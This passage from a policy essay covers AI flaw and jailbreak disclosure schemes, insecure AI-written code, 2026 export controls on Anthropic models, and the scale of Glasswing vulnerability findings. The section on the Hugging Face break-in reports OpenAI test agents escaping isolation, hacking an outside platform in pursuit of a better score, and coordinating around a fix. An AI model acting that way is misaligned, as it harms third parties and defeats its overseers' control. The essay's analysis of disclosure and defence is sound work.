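A second group of researchers, Longpre and colleagues, wants disclosure to cover flaws as well as vulnerabilities. They define a flaw almost exactly as the CERT guide defines a vulnerability, but replace "security policy" with a policy on safety, security or other undesirable effects. Their definition therefore covers biased answers and harm to a user's mental health, with or without an attacker. The policy can be implicit, so a reporter doesn't have to show that the developer broke a written promise, as participants at DEF CON had to in 2024. But people will disagree about which implicit policies exist, and Longpre and colleagues concede that choosing them involves value judgements.

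Their reporting site grew out of a 2025 proposal by researchers from Stanford, the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and other institutions. Stanford HAI's *A Framework to Report AI's Flaws* (2025) sets out the proposal's three parts. Reporters would use a standard form and follow rules of good conduct, such as not harming users. Companies would promise not to sue honest testers or close their accounts. A new coordination centre would pass reports between developers and keep a public record of known flaws and what companies had done about them. The argument for the centre is that AI flaws often transfer, so a trick that works on one model may well work on competitors' models.

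To design the site, Longpre and colleagues consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations and reviewed 12 existing reporting systems, run by AI companies, security bodies and groups that record AI incidents. Only 3 of the 12 let people report anonymously. The forms had between 7 and 53 fields. Most asked for the model's name but not its version or the product through which the reporter had used it, details that developers need to reproduce a flaw. Eight systems coordinated with other organisations in some way, but there was little evidence that AI developers shared reports with competitors. The 12 systems were among the best known, so the typical system is unlikely to be better.

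A harmless flaw can illustrate the difference the new site could make. Suppose a recipe app, a library help desk and a language tutor all use the same model. Someone using the recipe app notices that an odd string of punctuation makes the assistant answer in rhyme, whatever the app's instructions are.

Under the old process, she looks for a way to report the flaw to the recipe company, which may not have a reporting channel. If it does, its staff may decide that rhyming recipes leak no data and close the report. If they do act, they can block the string in their own app, but they can't retrain another company's model. The library and the language tutor won't find out unless someone passes the report on, or she guesses that they use the same model and contacts them herself. *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* (Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre, 2026) estimates that reporting a flaw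 to a dozen organisations could take a day or more.

She first answers three yes-or-no questions on FLARE-AI: whether the flaw has caused harm, whether someone could misuse it, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. The site does not accept such material and directs people who have it to the proper authorities. She then describes the flaw and names the model. Only six fields are required. The site turns her answers into a standard report that computers can process, and suggests recipients such as the model's developer, CERT/CC and public incident databases. If CERT/CC's staff think the flaw warrants it, they can alert all the affected companies, assign a CVE identifier and publish a note. The developer can then correct the model for all three products, and the library can block the string in the meantime.

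This route uses the existing security system for the part it does well, so FLARE-AI conflicts less with the 2022 workshop's position than it first appears to. But when the site launched in July 2026, it was a demo that could deliver reports to only a few organisations. No recipient has to act on a report, and CERT/CC can't alert the library if nobody knows which model the library uses. Longpre and colleagues leave the question of whether the site increases reporting or speeds up repairs to future research.

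In the WIRED article *You Can Now Sound the Alarm on AI Behaving Badly* (Knight, 2026), Ji calls FLARE-AI "a really good initiative" and agrees with its creators that existing reporting mechanisms are fragmented and that AI models are black boxes. She also supports "anything that makes AI more transparent", which fits her long-standing complaint that outsiders can't tell how companies test their models. Her comments are too brief to show her views on harder questions, such as whether companies should have to accept reports of harmful output.

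Rumman Chowdhury, who co-wrote the 2023 workshop report, was more cautious in the same article. She thought FLARE-AI could be useful to developers, but warned that such schemes can attract a flood of trivial reports and need the backing of a credible organisation. A bill introduced in the House of Representatives in June 2026 could help provide that backing. It would require NIST to develop standards for reporting AI flaws and to maintain a central database of those flaws.

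### A clearinghouse for jailbreaks

Transparency is hardest to achieve for jailbreaks that could help someone build a weapon. A researcher who posts one on social media gives it to everyone before the developer can respond, but Barton-Cooper and Gleave argue that researchers have few better options. OpenAI and Anthropic invite reports of jailbreaks related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, but only from members of their programmes who have signed a non-disclosure agreement. Anthropic's agreement covers even jailbreaks the company has already fixed. If the same method works on several companies' models, it is unclear whether the researcher may warn the other companies.

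Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI exclude jailbreaks from any disclosure programmes they have. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper emailed SpaceXAI, then called xAI, about a jailbreak that worked on many kinds of harmful request. His evidence included redacted instructions for a chemical weapon. He received only an automated reply.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave want an independent clearinghouse, modelled on the role CERT/CC has played for software since 1988. It would accept jailbreaks all year and grade them by a common standard, because a company that boasts of its model's safety has a reason to play down a successful attack. It would notify all affected developers and relevant government bodies at once, and give them a limited time to respond. It would then pay the researcher a bounty, help them publish, and release statistics on how quickly each company fixed its models. Until it exists, they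 want companies to publish their grading rules and let researchers describe their findings in general terms after a fix.

Anthropic has already shown that part of this is practical. Its newer programme for jailbreaks that help with hacking is open to anyone, requires no non-disclosure agreement and lets researchers tell other affected companies. Anthropic set it up after the US government reportedly cut off access to Claude Fable 5 over the model's hacking abilities, so outside pressure may have mattered more than persuasion. There may still be good reasons for stricter secrecy about jailbreaks related to biological weapons, since a description of an old jailbreak can help someone devise a new one.

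A clearinghouse would also hold working jailbreaks that criminals and foreign governments would want to steal. FLARE-AI reduces this risk by not storing reports by default, but a clearinghouse would need to keep jailbreaks for a while to grade them and coordinate repairs. The clearinghouse would also depend on AI companies to fund its bounties while publishing figures that might embarrass them. Barton-Cooper and Gleave have both found jailbreaks themselves, so they know first-hand how companies treat such reports and have an interest in better pay and credit for the work. Their proposal would not help someone whose chatbot gives biased answers without a jailbreak, so even if the clearinghouse succeeded, FLARE-AI would still be needed because it accepts a wider range of reports.

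## Who should secure software when AI writes code and finds vulnerabilities

AI also affects the security of ordinary software, because it can write code that contains weaknesses and find weaknesses in code that people wrote. Ji studied the first issue in 2024 and turned to the second in 2026. In both cases, her main concern is who should secure software.

### Code written by AI

In their November 2024 study of AI-generated code, Ji and colleagues described three kinds of risk:

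- Models write insecure code, and programmers accept it without checking.
- Attackers manipulate the models, for example by poisoning the training data so that a model recommends a malicious software package.
- Insecure AI code ends up in public repositories, where developers collect training data for the next generation of models.

To test the first risk, they gave five models the same 67 requests for code in the programming language C. The models were GPT-4, GPT-3.5-turbo, Code Llama, WizardCoder and Mistral, as they stood in early 2024. The requests came from a public dataset that its creators had designed to invite common and dangerous bugs. One was for a function that copies data into a 256-byte block of memory, with a note that this leaves plenty of room. A model may then leave out the check on the data's length. If someone sends 300 bytes, the extra 44 overwrite whatever comes next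 in memory, which can crash the program or let an attacker run their own code.

Ji and colleagues checked the answers with ESBMC, a tool that searches mathematically for any case in which a program would break a safety rule, such as reading past the end of a list. About 48% of the snippets compiled into runnable programs but contained at least one bug that ESBMC detected. About 30% passed. ESBMC couldn't give a result for the rest, some of which didn't compile. Every model produced buggy code for at least 40% of the requests, and the most common bugs were serious errors in handling memory.

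This doesn't mean that half of all AI-written code is insecure. The requests were meant to elicit insecure code, and C is much more prone to memory errors than newer languages such as Python. Three of the five models were small enough to run on the team's own virtual machines, and nobody reviewed the code as a software company would. Ji and colleagues call the result a rough upper bound on how much insecure code models produce with little human intervention. It may not be an upper bound, because ESBMC checks for only certain kinds of error and would miss, for example, a web page that failed to ask for a password.

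Of the earlier studies they cite, the one closest to ordinary use examined 452 snippets that GitHub Copilot had written for public projects. It found weaknesses in 32.8% of the Python snippets and 24.5% of the JavaScript snippets.

These figures are all out of date, since today's models are far more capable. But greater capability doesn't guarantee safer code. GPT-3.5 did slightly better than GPT-4 in the 2024 test, and a 2023 study by Meta found that models with more advanced coding skills were more likely to write insecure code. Ji and her colleagues suspected that this was partly because developers measured progress with popular benchmarks that checked whether code worked but not whether it was secure. They wanted leaderboards to rank models on security too.

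Their main policy claim has held up better than their figures. In 2024, users were mostly responsible for checking AI-written code. Large companies could rely on their existing reviews, but small businesses and individuals might lack the staff or not realise they needed to check. In a 2023 survey of 537 technology workers and managers, 76% thought AI code was more secure than human code. Experiments have produced mixed results on whether people with AI assistants write less secure code.

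Ji and her colleagues therefore argued that individual users should not bear the whole burden of securing AI-written code. AI developers could remove code with known vulnerabilities from their training data and test the code their models write. Companies that sell coding tools could build in security checks. Ji and her colleagues also wanted NIST and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect US networks, to extend "secure by design" principles to the models.

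An AI developer can't see where the code its model writes will run, and the same few lines may be harmless in a hobby project but dangerous on a bank's website. That is a good reason to leave some responsibility with the user's organisation, but not all of it. A florist who asks a chatbot for an order page has no practical way to tell whether the page exposes customers' addresses.

### The export controls on Mythos and Fable

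By 2026, the best models could find vulnerabilities well enough to worry the US government. On 7 April, Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, which lets selected partners use its Mythos model to look for weaknesses in critical software, as KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) explains. On 9 June, Anthropic released Mythos 5 to a small number of partners and Fable 5 to the public. Both use the same underlying model, but Fable 5 has much stronger guardrails against hacking.

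Three days later, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to obtain a licence before giving any foreign person, including its foreign employees, access to either model. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls the step unprecedented. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the letter gave no details of the security concern.

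Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) traces the order to a report by Amazon researchers, who had bypassed Fable 5's guardrails and got it to identify several software vulnerabilities and write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic says that many weaker models, including Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, could find the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested could produce the same demonstration. Anthropic had an obvious interest in reaching that conclusion, but if it is right, the order withheld nothing that an attacker couldn't get elsewhere.

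Ji gave a different explanation in a summer 2026 interview, Nexus Podcast's *Jessica Ji on Frontier AI Models and Cybersecurity*. She believed one cause was that officials suspected a South Korean company in Project Glasswing of having ties to China and feared that access to Mythos would leak through it. The two accounts are compatible. When Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick withdrew the controls on 30 June, he cited an evaluation of "diversion risks", according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. In export control, diversion means that something reaches someone who isn't supposed to have it.

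Anthropic had meanwhile trained a new filter that blocks the technique in the Amazon report more than 99% of the time, but also blocks harmless coding requests more often. Fable 5 returned on 1 July. S&P Global (2026) reported that an official later told Congress the controls had not gone through an interagency review and hadn't needed one.

Kahn (2026) reported in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* that Dean Ball, an AI policy expert who had briefly served in the Trump administration, called the order "cartoonish". Others blamed Anthropic for the order because it had told everyone how dangerous Mythos was.

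### Ji and Lohn's alternative

Ji and Andrew Lohn, a senior fellow at CSET, responded in July with a CyberScoop op-ed, *Why blocking AI models won’t stop the cyber threats they create* (2026). They argue that blocking a model is only a temporary solution because other companies soon catch up. Once a company abroad releases an open-weight model with the same abilities, access is nearly impossible to control. They see investing in defence as the only long-term solution.

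Ji and Lohn also don't think AI companies can lead that defence. Anthropic's Project Glasswing and OpenAI's similar initiative, Patch the Planet, both aim to help critical infrastructure and open-source software. Ji and Lohn welcome these programmes but say they fill a gap that the government created when it cut CISA's resources. AI companies can find vulnerabilities and write patches, but it is harder to make sure the patches work and to install them without breaking anything, especially in power or water systems that have few staff and must run continuously.

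Ji and Lohn want leaders to measure how exposed the country is to attack, test how systems perform under attack, and shorten recovery times. For a water company, this might mean listing which of its pumps an outsider could reach over the internet, hiring a team to attack a copy of the control system, and practising how to restore service from backups. These steps don't depend on which AI model the attacker has, or on whether the attacker uses AI at all. Ji and Lohn don't say in the op-ed how much this would cost or which agency should be in charge.

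In the podcast, Ji says she thinks defence moves more slowly than attack because a defender can't plug a model into a network and let it work alone, as it might disrupt other systems. An attacker can try a new model immediately and loses little if it fails. She had heard that people running the AI companies' defence programmes were still finding out which organisations to approach, and were starting with seminars on what AI can do.

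She also notes that Anthropic set up Project Glasswing independently, so officials depended on the company to tell them who had access and what was happening. This caused friction, and Ji sees the export controls as a "knee-jerk response" from a government that used whatever tool it had. She warns that such tools become less effective if overused.

Her remedy is stronger federal leadership. She found it unusual that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who has many other duties, had become the administration's main voice on AI and cybersecurity. She doubted that Congress would pass major AI legislation, but thought it could at least use annual spending bills to support agencies such as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing body. She recalled an earlier scare over funding for the CVE catalogue and complained that Congress had still not renewed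 a 2015 cybersecurity law. She welcomed Gold Eagle, a new federal initiative, but wished it had come in January.

Much of this would only restore what the government used to have, as Ji herself says. She thinks the country was less able to handle new threats in 2026 than a year or two earlier, and that even a return to the old baseline would help. The programme is modest given how serious she and Lohn consider the threat, but Congress could fund most of it without first agreeing on how to regulate AI.

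### The Hugging Face break-in

An incident that July illustrated the information gap better than the export controls had. OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of several models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased one, with some of their guardrails off. The models were supposed to work in isolation, but they found a way onto the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data, to look for the test's solutions. OpenAI (2026) acknowledged this on 21 July.

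Ji compares the episode to an exam in which the teacher locks a student in a classroom and goes home, and the student breaks out and burgles another building to find the answer key. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) complicates the comparison. It found that about 700 agents took part in the attack, and that they seemed mainly to be trying to understand how the scoring worked, not to steal answers. Her broader point still holds, because the agents attacked an outside company in pursuit of a better score although nobody had told them to.

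She called the break-in a wake-up call that could have been worse, and she drew two lessons from it. The first is that security teams may need new threat models, because they are used to human attackers who want money, data or secrets. An AI agent may attack a company that no criminal would bother with, for reasons that only make sense given its task.

The second is that outsiders know little about how AI companies test and use their most powerful models internally. Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026) supports her point. OpenAI had already discovered in early July that its agents had compromised one of its internal systems. It fixed the weakness, believed the problem was over and resumed training. Two days later, the agents found another way to coordinate. Someone outside the company might have asked for a longer pause, but only if they had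 known about the first breach.

The break-in also shows a limit of export controls. A rule about who may buy access to a model would not have stopped it, because the unreleased model was an internal prototype that OpenAI never intended to sell.

### The case for limits and the case for partnership

Even temporary limits on access could be valuable because they give defenders a head start, and a defender has to fix many weaknesses while an attacker needs to find only one. Project Glasswing's partners had two months with Mythos before Fable 5 came out, and some used the time well. In a May update, Anthropic reported that the latest release from the security company Palo Alto Networks contained over five times as many patches as usual, and that Oracle was fixing vulnerabilities several times faster than before.

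This is a much better argument for staged release, in which trusted defenders get a model first, than for the June order, which took the models away from defenders too. Anthropic restored Mythos 5 to a group of US organisations only after the government gave its approval on 26 June, so even they lost two weeks of work. In their op-ed, Ji and Lohn criticise the export controls but say little about staged release, which is harder to dismiss.

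Staged release still leaves out defenders who aren't on the list. Willison (2026) argues in *OpenAI's accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened* that unequal access to models is making it harder to secure software. Hugging Face, for instance, was using open-source models to investigate the attack before OpenAI's team got in touch, and was given access to OpenAI's restricted cyber programme only afterwards. Anthropic has since widened access for vetted security teams, but it still decides who qualifies.

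Others prefer closer partnership between government and AI companies, because the companies have the models, the computing power and the specialists, while rebuilding CISA might take years. In May, Microsoft, Google and xAI agreed to let the government test unreleased models, according to CSET's *Microsoft, Google and xAI will let the government test their AI models* (2026). After the export controls ended, Anthropic promised officials earlier access to its models, faster warnings about jailbreaks and computing power for joint research. These promises would narrow the information gap Ji describes.

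Ji doesn't oppose partnership, and she credits the companies with good intentions, but she objects that their incentives can change. They compete fiercely and need to make money, and an approaching release date may leave a security team less time for testing than it wants. A voluntary promise also depends on the company's willingness to keep it when the news is bad. Partnership is probably the quickest way to find and patch flaws, but it doesn't make anyone responsible for helping a small water company install the patches.

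### Is the extra time long enough?

The disagreement over access limits is largely about how long they delay attackers and how much defenders can fix in the meantime. Ji says people often put the gap between the best models and open-weight ones at six to nine months, though she questions whether anyone knows. The gap may be shorter. Her op-ed with Lohn cites early research suggesting that GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, might already match the latest Anthropic and OpenAI models at cybersecurity. That was about three months after Project Glasswing began. Anthropic said at the end of June that Mythos 5 was still better than any other model at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, so the gap may not have closed completely.

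Defenders have fixed few of the flaws that Anthropic has reported in open-source software. An early count in The Next Web listed 1,094 confirmed serious flaws and 97 patches. By September, according to VulnCheck, a security company, Anthropic's public ledger contained 26,153 findings, 202 of them marked as fixed. About two months later, VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) put the totals at 37,966 findings and 217 fixes, an increase of nearly 800 findings for every new fix.

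These numbers make the situation look worse than it is. Anthropic had made only 7,349 of the findings public, and some findings are duplicates or mistakes. The volunteers who maintain curl, a common tool for transferring data, rejected 19 of 34 published reports as not being vulnerabilities. KIberblick, replying to VulnCheck, points out that the ledger also leaves out flaws that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco find and quietly patch in their own products. The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026) reports that Project Glasswing had verified at least 129,000 flaws by October, so the flaws left out could be most of the total.

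Some flaws are also more urgent than others. VulnCheck counted 442 entries in the CVE catalogue that credit Anthropic, and knew of only two that attackers had exploited. Defenders who can tell which flaws matter most don't need to fix all 37,966 before a rival model arrives. But attackers may have exploited so few partly because few people have had access to the best models so far, in which case the number could rise quickly.

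The evidence suggests that a head start of six to nine months is useful to large software companies but much too short for many open-source projects, which often depend on a few volunteers. Ji and colleagues made a similar prediction about AI-written code in 2024, expecting well-resourced organisations to cope much better than small ones. The evidence also supports her view that limits alone can't solve the problem. Limits may still be useful, though, and a few extra months would help more if governments or companies paid for more people to check reports and write patches.

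Writing a patch is only part of the work, because it protects nobody until users install it. A hospital may have to wait months until it can safely restart a critical machine. Ji said in the podcast that she would love someone to estimate how many months, or even years, the work will take. Counts of flaws found and patches written can't provide that estimate, because they don't include how many systems still run the old version.
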